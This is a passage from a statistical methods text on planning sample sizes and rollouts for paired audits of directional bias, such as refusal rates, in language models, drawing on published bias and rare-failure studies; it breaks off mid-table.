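An auditor with only a calculator for independent sets can approximate the number of pairs by multiplying the count per set by 1 − ρ. In the example, 1,471 × 0.70 is 1,030. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* warns that this shortcut gives half the correct number with two popular tools, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr, because of what they count as the sample size. Documented examples for the two tools don't support this claim. Champely (2020), in *pwr.2p.test*, gives an example with a power of 0.60 for 80 observations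 per sample, which matches the full count per set. UCLA's *two independent proportions power analysis* shows G\*Power returning 121 people per group for rates of 30% and 15%, where the halved count would be about 60. The shortcut is safe with either tool if the user reads the result as the size of one set, not the total.

### How much pairing saves in practice

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* used public leaderboard data to make 40 comparisons, covering every pair of five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. The median comparison needed 2.15 times as many questions with an unpaired test as with a paired one. The middle half of these ratios ran from 1.60 to 2.75, and the full range was 1.33 to 5.39. The ratios closely followed the theoretical value of 1/(1 − ρ), so the median corresponds to a correlation of a little over 0.5. The paper describes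 the unpaired calculation as Miller's, but Miller states that his sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis, so the saving is over unpaired calculations in general.

A second leaderboard shows that the number of questions needed to detect a gap between two models can depend more on their correlation than on the size of the gap. On MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions, two models from one series, calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b, differed by 1.2 percentage points. Their correlation was 0.92, and they disagreed on 3% of the questions. Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz differed by 1.9 points, but their correlation was 0.45 and they disagreed on 26%. Detecting the 1.2-point gap takes about 1,700 questions, while detecting the 1.9-point gap takes about 5,800.

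These figures come from pairs of models, whereas an audit compares one model's responses to two nearly identical prompts. Randomness in the responses keeps their correlation lower than the similarity of the prompts might suggest. In the original auditor's data it is only 0.31. That auditor would have needed 312 pairs, or 435 requests per side with independent sets. A small pilot gives a better estimate of the correlation than any leaderboard.

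The paper also classed a comparison as unresolved if its benchmark had too few questions to detect a true gap of the observed size with a power of 0.80. Eleven of the 40 comparisons were unresolved: all seven with gaps of up to 2 percentage points and four of the ten with gaps between 2 and 5 points. When the correlations were raised or lowered by 0.10, the count stayed between 9 and 12.

A gap can be statistically significant and still be labeled "unresolved". It is significant at 1.96 standard errors from zero but resolved only at 2.80, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. On HellaSwag, a benchmark with 10,042 questions, one gap of 0.46 points had a p-value of 0.049 under the normal approximation, but reliably detecting a true gap of that size would take about 20,000 questions. For a single comparison, as the paper acknowledges, the label adds nothing to the p-value, because both depend only on the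 number of standard errors. The label is more useful for planning the next benchmark, and the sample-size formula seems trustworthy for that purpose. In three comparisons with gaps of 6 to 10 points, random subsets of the recommended size reached a power of 0.80 to 0.83.

### Graded scores

Refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, but an auditor can also score each response, for example from 1 to 5 for how fully it helps. This can reveal a bias among pairs in which the model complied with both requests but put less effort into one. The formula becomes simpler:

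N = (2.80 × σ_D / δ)²

Here δ is the difference in average score that the auditor wants to detect, and σ_D is the standard deviation of the score differences within pairs. The correlation enters through σ_D:

σ_D² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the scores for each side. If both are 1 point and the correlation is 0.5, σ_D is also 1 point, and detecting a difference of 0.1 points takes about 785 pairs. A correlation of 0.8 reduces this to about 315.

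Miller's formula is the same, with the variance V in place of σ_D², but his example of 969 questions contains an error. The example assumes that two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. Each score then has a variance of 1/12, so V is 1/12 + 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/12. Miller gives 1/9, which would require a correlation of one third. With the correct V, the example needs about 727 questions.

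Few auditors know σ_D in advance, so they usually have to estimate it from a pilot. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, a pilot of 30 pairs gives an estimate with a standard error of about 13%. Because the formula squares σ_D, the percentage error in N is about twice as large, so a cautious auditor would choose a sample well above the calculated N.

### Why a first significant result is not a power calculation

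*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* paired the grades that five open models gave to student essays with human reference grades for the same essays. To find how many essays were needed before the 95% confidence interval for the average difference excluded zero, the researchers started with five essays and added five at a time, computing each interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples.

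The required sample size varied widely. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, the median was 5 and the maximum was 85. On ASAP 2.0, a set of American school essays, the median was 10, but a tenth of the settings needed about 176 or more, and one needed 1,460. On the third dataset, DREsS, the interval never excluded zero in 2 of the 60 settings.

The formula predicts much of this variation. Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest grader in the study, scored grammar on ELLIPSE about one point too low when its prompt listed only the names of the traits. The published agreement figures imply a σ_D of roughly 0.6 points, so the bias is larger than the noise in a single essay, and a handful of essays is enough to detect it. When the same model graded the content of DREsS essays with a full rubric in the prompt, it was off by 0.72 points on average, but its errors in the two directions almost canceled,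 leaving a bias of 0.02. That grader is inaccurate, but its directional bias is too small to matter, and detecting it would take well over 10,000 essays.

The study's numbers are nonetheless too small to use as planned sample sizes. When an interval only just excludes zero, the observed bias is about 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true bias equals the observed one, a new sample of the same size is equally likely to show a larger or a smaller bias, and a smaller one will give an interval that includes zero. The power is therefore about 0.50. For a power of 0.80, the true bias must be 2.80 standard errors from zero, which requires (2.80/1.96)², or about 2.04, times as many essays.

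For Llama 3.1 70B on ASAP 2.0, with a full rubric in the prompt, the study reports required sample sizes of 515 essays for one part of the dataset and 1,460 for the other. A power of 0.80 requires roughly 1,050 and 2,980. As a separate check, the formula gives a similar figure of around 2,300 essays, using the average bias over both parts (0.05 points) and the implied σ_D (about 0.86).

An auditor who copied the procedure while collecting data would also risk false positives, because checking the interval after every five essays and stopping the first time it excludes zero creates many chances to find a bias that doesn't exist. The smallest samples are especially risky. If an unbiased grader is equally likely to err up or down, its first five errors all point the same way 6.25% of the time, and the bootstrap interval then always excludes zero.

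### What 1,350 pairs can detect

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one of the larger paired evaluations from a developer, with 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 9 types of task and 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The prompts in each pair ask for help from opposing political perspectives, for example one with Democratic healthcare policies and the other with Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded responses from six then-current models on whether both sides got help of similar depth and quality, whether the responses acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

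The post contains no power calculation, but the matched-pair formula gives the difference that a design of this size can detect in a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal. That difference depends on the discordance rate, so the table covers a range of assumed rates.

| Assumed discordance rate | Expected discordant pairs | Smallest detectable difference in rates | Corresponding split |
|---|---|---|---|
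| 2% | 27 | 1.1 points | 77:23 |
| 5% | 68 | 1.7 points | 67:33 |
| 10% | 135 | 2.4 points | 62:38 |
| 20% | 270 | 3.4 points | 59:41 |
| 30% | 405 | 4.2 points | 57:43 |

Refusals are near the top of the table because they were rare. Anthropic reports refusal rates of 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5% for Claude Opus 4.1, 9% for Llama 4 and almost zero for Grok 4. If Sonnet refused 3% of all prompts, at most 6% of its pairs could be discordant. At that limit, the design could detect a difference between refusal rates of about 3.9% for one side and 2.1% for the other. The difference is small in absolute terms, but one side would be refused nearly twice as often.

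The main result is an even-handedness score, which was 94% for Sonnet 4.5, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A pair loses points when its two responses differ in quality, whichever side gets the worse one, so the score measures inconsistency and not direction. It still indicates how much information about direction the data might hold. If 94% means that 6% of pairs were uneven, Sonnet had 81 uneven pairs, enough to detect a lean of roughly two to one towards one political side. Llama 4 would have had 459, enough to detect a split of about 57:43.

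The formula also applies to comparisons between models on the same pairs. Anthropic calls the 3-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet very small, which is a judgment about its importance, since 1,350 independent pairs are probably enough to detect it. Even if no pair were uneven for both models, which would make 9% of pairs discordant between them, that sample could detect a gap of 2.3 points. Anthropic also cautions that results may vary between runs by more than the reported confidence intervals.

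These figures all treat the pairs as independent, which is optimistic. Nine task types and 150 topics make exactly 1,350 combinations, so each topic seems to appear in nine pairs, and a model that shows bias on gun control in an essay may well show it in a story too. In the worst case, the nine pairs on a topic would carry no more information than one. The design would then have the power of 150 pairs and, at a discordance rate of 10%, could detect only differences of at least 7.2 points. The same limit applies to an analysis of a single task type, which would also have 150 pairs.

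The discordance rate also depends on what the grader counts as a difference. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader, in which the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one response was clearly more persuasive, while Claude rated it as uneven. A stricter rule finds more uneven pairs, but it helps a test of direction only if the additional pairs lean toward the same side. If the true difference between the sides is 3 points, a test with 1,350 pairs and a discordance rate of 10% has a power of 0.94. The power drops to 0.52 if the grader also flags trivial differences that favor either side equally often, raising the discordance rate to 30%.

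## Why a rare response raises the number of rollouts

### Dividing by the discordance rate

An audit of a rare response consists mostly of pairs with matching outcomes, which add nothing to the test. For the average number of discordant pairs, N × d, to reach the required number of informative answers, m, the auditor has to send

N = m/d

pairs. The table shows how many pairs it takes to get the 30 informative answers that the exact test needs for a 75:25 split. The second column gives refusal rates that would produce each discordance rate along with a 75:25 split, assuming that the two responses in a pair are independent.

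| Discordance rate | Refusal rates for A and B | Pairs for 30 discordant pairs on average | Pairs for a 90% chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% and 10% | 100 | about 120 |
| 10% | 7.7% and 2.7% | 300 | about 370 |
| 2% | 1.5% and 0.5% | 1,500 | about 1,860 |
| 0.2% | 0.15% and 0.05% | 15,000 | about 18,600 |

Each pair takes two rollouts, so the same lean that costs 200 rollouts at a discordance rate of 30% costs 30,000 at 0.2%.

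The discordance rate can't be high if the response is rare. Every refusal falls in a pair where the model refuses either one request or both, which gives

d = p_A + p_B − 2 × p_AB

where p_A and p_B are the refusal rates for the two sides and p_AB is the share of pairs in which the model refuses both requests. In the original auditor's data, that is 10% + 5% − 2 × 2.5%, or 10%. If the two responses are independent, p_AB is p_A × p_B, which is negligible when both rates are low. With rates of 1.5% and 0.5%, for example, d is 1.985%, practically the sum of the two rates. The sum is also a ceiling. A model that refuses 1% of the requests about each side can't produce more than 2% discordant pairs, however biased it is.

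The auditor has to guess d before the audit. G\*Power requires the user to enter it directly, according to *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, a methods paper from psychology.

The plan also needs a margin for chance. With 1,500 pairs and a discordance rate of 2%, the number of discordant pairs has a standard deviation of 5.4, and nearly half of such audits have fewer than 30. A 90% chance of reaching 30 takes up to a quarter more pairs (last column of the table). An auditor who can easily write more requests could instead keep sending pairs until 30 have been discordant. The test remains valid as long as the decision to stop depends only on the number of discordant pairs and not on which side they favor.

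### Doubling a rate or adding five points

With independent sets of prompts, detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 prompts per side. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,320, although the rate doubles in both cases. For a fixed gap in percentage points, a rare response takes fewer prompts than a common one. Telling 1% from 6% takes about 210 prompts per side, while telling 47.5% from 52.5% takes about 1,570.

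| Refusal rate for B | Prompts per side if A's rate is double | Prompts per side if A's rate is 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23,510 | 158 |
| 1% | 2,319 | 211 |
| 5% | 435 | 435 |
| 10% | 199 | 686 |
| 25% | 58 | 1,251 |

The smallest counts are rough, because the formula is a large-sample approximation.

The matched-pair formula shows why the two columns run in opposite directions. When the gap δ is small compared with d, the formula simplifies to

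N ≈ 7.84 × d/δ²

where 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. For a fixed gap, N is proportional to d, so a rarer response makes the audit cheaper. Fewer pairs differ for reasons unrelated to the side, and the gap stands out more clearly. Replacing δ with d(2q − 1), where q is the favored side's share of the discordant pairs, gives

N ≈ 7.84 / (d × (2q − 1)²)

For a fixed split, N is inversely proportional to d. Doubling a low rate produces a split of roughly 67:33 whatever the rate is, so the test always needs about 70 informative answers, and collecting them takes more rollouts when the response is rare.

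Which of the two effects matters depends on what the auditor wants to claim. If the concern is how many people a model turns away, the gap in percentage points is the right measure. A rise from 1% to 2% means one extra refusal per 100 requests for side A, while a rise from 10% to 20% means ten. An auditor who considers one extra refusal per 100 negligible doesn't need to run 2,320 prompts per side. Much smaller gaps can matter when the number of requests is large or the response is more serious, such as an insult. A gap of 0.1 percentage points over 10 million requests means 10,000 extra refusals.

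A relative measure suits the claim that the side influences the model's decision, and it allows comparisons between kinds of request with very different refusal rates. Martorell and colleagues report odds ratios for this reason. An odds ratio also gives the same size of effect whether we count refusals or compliances, which a simple ratio of rates does not. For example, if refusals rise from 1% to 2%, the refusal rate doubles, but the compliance rate falls only from 99% to 98%. The odds ratio is 2.02 for refusal and 1/2.02 for compliance.

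The absolute gap is usually the better starting point for planning, because an auditor can judge whether it matters without knowing the base rate. Reporting both measures afterwards requires no extra rollouts.

### When only one side gets the response

The relative effect is most extreme when a response occurs for one side and never for the other. Suppose a model refuses 2% of the requests about A and none of those about B. Every discordant pair then goes against A, and the exact test needs only six such pairs to reach significance.

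If 2% of pairs are discordant, the auditor needs about 395 pairs for an 80% chance of getting at least six discordant ones. With 300 pairs, the average would be six, but the chance of getting at least six would be only about 55%. The margin above 300 is proportionally larger than the margin for 30 discordant pairs, because small counts vary more relative to their average. If the model refuses A's requests 0.2% of the time, the auditor needs about 3,950 pairs for the same 80% chance.

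These numbers are a lower limit for any audit of a rare response with this test, because they apply to the most one-sided bias possible, in which the model refuses requests about only one side. If a model refuses at most 2% of the requests about either side, the exact test needs at least about 395 pairs to reach a power of 0.80.

### What zero events can rule out

An audit of a rare response may well find no instances of it at all. Suppose the true rate is p and the auditor collects n independent rollouts. The probability that none of them shows the response is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of this result is the solution of

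(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact upper limit derived in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 rollouts contain no refusals, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/300, or about 1%, for the refusal rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The limit is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% in the upper tail, which changes the 3 to about 3.7.

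The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. Fifty rollouts without a refusal give a limit of about 6%, but the true rate could be 6%, 0.06% or zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that using the rule to assign frequencies to side effects can make an effect that nobody observed seem more common than it is.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes how rare events can mislead a study of language models. The study triggered tool failures at random, at rates as low as 1 in 10,000, in cells of 50 trials each. At the three rarest rates, all 90 cells contained no failures. In a summary curve, this "empty tail" looks the same as an effect that has fallen to zero. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000, 95% of 50-trial cells would contain no failures by chance, and the share is even higher at the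 two lower rates. Only 2.4 failures were expected across all 90 cells.

Zero events on both sides are even less informative about directional bias. If a model refuses none of 1,000 matched pairs, the rule of three limits each side's refusal rate to about 0.3%. But with no discordant pairs, the data are compatible with any split of refusals between the sides, including one in which every refusal would go against A. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared a model before and after it was trained to write more secure code. With 2,000 rollouts from each version, there were typically no failures in either, which limits both rates to 0.15% but doesn't show whether the training helped. It took a few hundred thousand rollouts to establish that it did.

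### OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The estimate comes from a representative sample of real traffic, which OpenAI graded by the same method as its political bias evaluation. OpenAI does not report the sample size or the number of biased responses in the sample.

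If the 0.01% figure is a 95% upper limit and the sample contained no biased responses, the rule of three implies a sample of at least 30,000 responses (3/0.0001). With one biased response the minimum rises to about 47,000, and with five to about 105,000. OpenAI handles enough traffic to sample on this scale, so the figure is plausible, but readers can't tell whether it is an upper limit or a point estimate with its own margin of error.

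The choice of denominator matters as much as the sample size. OpenAI attributes the low rate of biased responses partly to the rarity of politically slanted queries. If 1% of responses dealt with politics, a rate of 0.01% over all responses would allow up to 1% of the political ones to be biased. At that rate, a billion responses could include up to 100,000 biased ones.

The estimate also covers bias in any direction. To find out whether the biased responses lean towards one party, OpenAI would have to collect enough of them. At a rate of 0.01%, getting the 30 needed to detect a 75:25 split would take about 300,000 sampled responses. Detecting a 60:40 split would take about 2 million.

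OpenAI's main evaluation needs fewer rollouts because it uses prompts that are more likely to produce bias. It covers 100 topics with five questions each, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but moderately biased on charged ones, and strongly charged liberal prompts affected them more than charged conservative ones. Comparing the two charged questions on each topic gives 100 matched pairs of graded scores, enough to detect an average difference of about 0.28 standard deviations of the within-pair differences with a power of 0.80. Those 200 responses therefore provide more information about the direction of bias than a far larger sample of ordinary traffic, but they show how the models answer a kind of question that few users ask.

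### How PowerBench found small nationality biases

PowerBench, the audit by Martorell and colleagues, shows how base rates affect sensitivity within one study. It includes 192 requests of each of three types. In self-empowerment requests, the user gains power without taking it from anyone. In disempowerment requests, someone else loses power and the user gains nothing. In power-grabbing requests, the user takes power from someone else. Another 192 requests serve as controls. They shift no power, but a cautious assistant might decline them for other reasons, such as dark content or privacy.

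The nationality tests gave the affected party's nationality in the request and the user's country in the system prompt. The main comparison put the user on the US side and the affected party on the China side, then swapped them. It combined two pairings, the US with China and a US ally with a China ally, so each model answered 384 matched pairs per request type, with one response per prompt.

| Request type | Refusal rate, no nationalities | Refusal rate, with nationalities | Changed verdicts per model | Smallest split detectable in one model |
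|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% | 7.7% | about 26 | 76:24 |
| Disempowerment | 14.5% | 23.1% | 51 | 69:31 |
| Power grabbing | 23.6% | 31.6% | 57 | 68:32 |
| Control | 20.3% | 24.7% | 37 | 72:28 |

The first three numerical columns are averages over the 24 models, and the last applies the formula for m. The changed verdicts are the discordant pairs. Self-empowerment requests produced the fewest discordant pairs because models rarely refused them. But the control requests produced fewer than the disempowerment requests despite a slightly higher refusal rate. A high refusal rate doesn't produce discordant pairs if the model refuses the same requests whichever side they name.

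An audit's sensitivity also depends on the model. Grok 4.3 refused 35.1% (about 202) of the 576 power-shifting requests without nationalities, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused 1.0% (about six). If Gemini refused each of two versions of these requests at that rate, at most 12 of the 576 pairs would be discordant. An audit large enough to detect a bias in Grok could therefore be too small to detect one in Gemini.

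The researchers first tested whether individual models leaned in either direction, using the absolute value of their index of direction, (b − c)/(b + c). This value is usually positive even for an unbiased model, because changes rarely split exactly in half. With four changes, for example, a 3-to-1 split gives 0.5. They therefore subtracted the value expected from fair coin flips. Across the three power-shifting types, the models exceeded that value by 0.14 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.19. In a comparison between two neutral countries, whose order was arbitrary, the excess was −0.004.

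An excess of 0.14 corresponds to a typical split of roughly 60:40. Detecting that split in a single model takes about 194 informative answers, but the average model had 134 across the three types. Few models had enough answers for the split to be detected reliably in each one alone, though a test across all 24 detected it easily.

Pooling mattered even more for detecting the direction the models shared, which was barely visible in the raw gaps of at most 1.7 percentage points. Between versions of the same request, the odds of refusing a disempowerment request were 0.83 times as high when the party losing power was on the US side. That is a split of about 55:45 among changed verdicts, which takes nearly 800 informative answers to detect. One model supplied 51, and all 24 together supplied about 1,200. These answers are not independent, because every model answered the same requests, so the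 researchers used a statistical model that allows for differences between prompts and between models.

A broader comparison paired the US with its allies, its rivals, neutral countries and China. The odds of refusal when the US was the affected party were 0.79 times the odds when it was the user for disempowerment, and 0.84 times for power grabbing. Models were more willing to help others take power from the US than to help US users take power from others. For self-empowerment the ratio was 1.15, so models favored US users when nobody lost power. The comparison showed no net bias for or against China, although models were more reluctant to help China take power from its allies or from neutral countries. The control requests showed no nationality bias in any of these tests.

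The result describes an average over models. Testing whether one model disfavors US users would require several times as many requests to that model. The researchers also weighted the models by their traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. This brings the average closer to what users encounter, but it gives a single model 40% of the weight.

### Choosing requests the model sometimes refuses

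An auditor can reduce the number of rollouts by choosing requests that the model refuses about half the time. If the model refuses a request with probability r whichever side the request names, the pair is discordant with probability 2r(1 − r), which is 50% when r is 50% and 3.9% when r is 2%. Getting 30 discordant pairs then takes about 60 pairs at a refusal rate of 50% and about 765 at a rate of 2%.

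The saving is real only if the lean is as strong near the boundary as elsewhere. Suppose naming A instead of B multiplies the odds of refusal by ψ. For independent responses, the ratio of pairs in which the model refuses only A's request to pairs in which it refuses only B's is

p_A(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_A)) = ψ

which doesn't depend on how often the model refuses. If ψ is 3 for every request, the split is 75:25 for borderline and rarely refused requests alike, and an audit of borderline requests finds the same lean at a fraction of the cost.

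PowerBench suggests that this assumption can fail. When an AI agent instead of a human asked for help with power grabbing, the index of direction against the agent was 0.61 if the affected party was an individual and 0.28 if it was a whole society. Yet models refused the requests about societies more often (41.3% of the time, compared with 13.8% for individuals, when a human asked). The nationality results are stronger evidence against the assumption. An auditor who tested only power grabbing, because it produces the most refusals, would conclude that models disfavor US users, but the lean went the other way in self-empowerment requests, which models rarely refuse.

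Results from borderline requests therefore support claims only about borderline requests. This is enough for some audits, since bias can most affect decisions that a model could easily make either way. To draw conclusions about ordinary use, the auditor also needs a sample of ordinary requests, or at least requests at several levels of risk to check whether the split stays stable.

Small changes in wording can be enough to reach the boundary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, none intended to trick the models under test. The rare response here was a harmful answer, not a refusal. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the most effective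 paraphrase.

This selection can create a bias, however. If the auditor keeps the requests that the model refused when they named A, some of those refusals were due to chance, and A's refusal rate in that data will look too high. It is safer to select requests using a version that names neither side, then collect new rollouts for both A and B.

### Making the rare response common in another model

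An auditor with access to a model's internals can alter the model instead of the requests. The response counts then describe only the altered model, so the auditor has to convert them into an estimate for the original model.

Importance sampling estimates how often the original model shows a behavior by reweighting responses sampled from an altered model. The auditor gives each response that shows the behavior a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and counts the rest as zero. If the altered model produces a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original produces it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.001. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original rate, provided the altered model can produce every response the original can.

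Angell and colleagues made models less safe by adding a vector to their internal activations, then reweighted the sampled responses to estimate how often the original models would produce unsafe ones. On five open models, these estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, while 500 direct samples would contain no unsafe response about 95% of the time at that rate.

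Another method, logit-path extrapolation, blends the next-token probabilities of the original model with those of a less safety-trained variant, measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, and extends the trend to the original model. It relies on the observation that the logarithm of the failure rate changes roughly linearly as the blend shifts from one model to the other.

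Reichherzer and colleagues developed a procedure that estimates a rare failure rate from only one labeled batch. They take the change that safety fine-tuning made to a base model's next-token log-probabilities and reverse it, continuing past the base model until failures are frequent. In their main example, one batch of 1,024 rollouts contained 124 failures, a rate of 12%. From the token probabilities of those failures, they calculate how quickly the rate falls along the path, without measuring a second point. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling.

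The main weakness is the assumption of a straight line. The fine-tuned model in that example lies 5.5 steps from the batch. If the rate falls by a factor of 5 per step, it drops from 12% to about 1.7 in 100,000. If the true factor were 6, the rate would be about 0.6 in 100,000, so a modest error in the slope would make the estimate nearly three times too high. The line also bends where failures become very common, so the procedure rejects batches with a failure rate above 50%. Reichherzer and colleagues say that part of the close agreement in their first example was luck.

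The altered model may also fail in different ways from the original. A model might refuse requests about A mainly by claiming to lack information, while its altered version refuses them with a moral lecture. A measurement based on the lectures could then miss most of the refusals that users of the original would see. In one coding task, none of the original model's failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures, and reweighting gave about one eightieth of the true rate. Extrapolation was only 31% too high in that case, but in two others it gave about one eighth of the true rate and about five times the true rate. The evidence is also limited to one model family, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code.

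To detect directional bias, an auditor would have to estimate the rate for each side separately and compare them, and a factor of three is too coarse for that. On the simpler coding tasks, estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.78. If the errors for A and B were independent and this large, the estimated rates would have to differ by a factor of about five for the difference to be significant, and the true rates by a factor of about ten for the test to have a power of 0.80. Errors that affect both sides equally would cancel, which could make the comparison much more precise, but neither study tested this.

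Each side also needs its own slope, because safety training may itself have introduced the bias. If so, a variant without that training would treat A and B alike, and a shared slope couldn't show the bias emerging along the path. For rare refusals, the auditor would also need a variant that refuses more often than the original, whereas these studies used less cautious variants to make harmful or insecure answers more common.

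Both methods estimate how often a response occurs for particular prompts, and both need token probabilities that many commercial models don't expose. Angell and colleagues chose prompts with a measurable chance of a bad response, and say that a valuable next step would be to produce estimates for a realistic distribution of safe prompts. An auditor who wants to describe ordinary use still has to sample ordinary requests, even if measuring each one takes little compute.

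## More prompts or more rollouts per prompt

An auditor who has run out of matched pairs can still run each prompt several times. A model may refuse a borderline request on some rollouts and comply on others, so several rollouts give a better estimate of how often it refuses that request. But ten rollouts of one prompt give less information about bias, sometimes much less, than one rollout each of ten prompts.

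### Two parts of the variance

Suppose the auditor sends N matched pairs and collects K rollouts of each prompt, or 2NK responses in all. For each pair, the auditor takes the share of A's rollouts that the model refused and subtracts the share for B. The estimated bias is the average of these differences, and its variance is

V = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NK)

The between-prompt variance, σ_b², measures how much the true difference between the sides varies from pair to pair. The sampling variance, σ_w², is the average over pairs of r_A(1 − r_A) + r_B(1 − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the model's probabilities of refusing the two requests. Extra pairs reduce the contribution of both to the variance of the estimated bias, but extra rollouts per pair reduce only the contribution of σ_w².

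The original auditor found a discordance rate of 10% and a difference of 5 percentage points, so the variance of a single pair's score was 0.10 − 0.0025 = 0.0975. With one rollout per prompt, the auditor can't tell how much of this variance lies between prompts and how much comes from sampling. If a fifth lies between prompts (σ_b² = 0.0195) and the rest comes from sampling (σ_w² = 0.078), then detecting the 5-point difference with K rollouts per prompt requires 7.84 × (σ_b² + σ_w²/K)/0.05² pairs.

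| Rollouts per prompt | Variance per pair | Pairs needed | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0975 | 306 | 612 |
| 2 | 0.0585 | 184 | 736 |
| 4 | 0.0390 | 123 | 984 |
| 10 | 0.0273 | 86 | 1,720 |
| 100 | 0.0203 | 64 | 12,800 |
| Unlimited | 0.0195 | 62 | – |

(The first row is slightly below the 312 pairs calculated earlier because this version uses the same variance for the threshold and the power.)

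With four rollouts per prompt, the two parts of the variance are equal. Going from 4 to 10 saves 37 pairs but requires 736 more responses, and going beyond 10 can save at most another 24 pairs. Miller likewise advises that more rollouts hardly matter once σ_w²/K is much smaller than σ_b². In his example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes the sampling variance twice the between-question variance. Compared with one rollout per question, two cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

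Published estimates of how much variance comes from questions and how much from sampling noise differ because they concern different quantities. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, to differences between questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) instead analyzed differences between the scores of two models on the same questions. This pairing canceled much of the variation in difficulty, and sampling noise was usually the larger part of what remained. On the coding test HumanEval, which has 164 questions, a typical paired comparison with one answer per question needs a gap of about 8 points to reach significance. Averaging away the sampling noise lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

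A bias audit is closer to Wang's case, since it compares one model's responses to two nearly identical prompts. Repeated rollouts should therefore help more in an audit than the MMLU figure suggests.

### The best number of rollouts for a budget

The table favors one rollout per prompt if the total number of responses is the only constraint. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result for averages in general: when the number of responses is fixed and prompts are independent and take no extra resources to add, variance is lowest with one response per prompt.

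Prompts are rarely free, though. Let c_w be the cost of writing one matched pair and c_r the cost of running both its prompts once. The audit costs N(c_w + K × c_r), so for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to

(σ_b² + σ_w²/K) × (c_w + K × c_r)

Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives

K* = √((c_w/c_r) × (σ_w²/σ_b²))

If writing and checking a pair costs $1 and running it costs 1 cent, the cost ratio is 100. The variance ratio in the example is 4, so the best K is √400, or 20. If writing a pair costs the same as running it, the best K is 2. K doesn't need to be exactly optimal. At a cost ratio of 100, using 10 or 40 rollouts instead of 20 raises the variance by only 7%, but a single rollout makes it 3.5 times as large.

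Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested such a tradeoff on two ways for a model to search the web before answering. They spent about 34 million tokens on each of three designs:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than that of the design with five answers per search. But comparing the two designs by dollar cost was inconclusive at every search price, including zero. Fees depended partly on discounts for repeated input, so the same number of tokens could cost different amounts. An auditor should therefore use actual prices in the formula, not just token counts.

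Using the formula also requires estimating σ_w²/σ_b² from a pilot with at least two rollouts per prompt, though two may be too few. On the same 48 questions, Ning and colleagues attributed 69.5% of the variance to differences between questions when they used two searches per question, but 31.6% when they used five.

When no new prompts are available, rewording existing ones can be a better use of money than repeating them exactly. The budget plan in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses all the available questions before adding reworded versions. Rewordings give the auditor fresh rollouts and also average over the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

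### Claims about these prompts and claims about prompts in general

The between-prompt variance matters only if the auditor wants to generalize beyond the prompts tested. For a claim about a fixed set of prompts, the variance of the estimate is σ_w²/(NK), which falls toward zero as K grows. The next table gives both standard errors for the original auditor's 400 pairs.

| Rollouts per prompt | Standard error, these 400 pairs | Standard error, requests of this kind |
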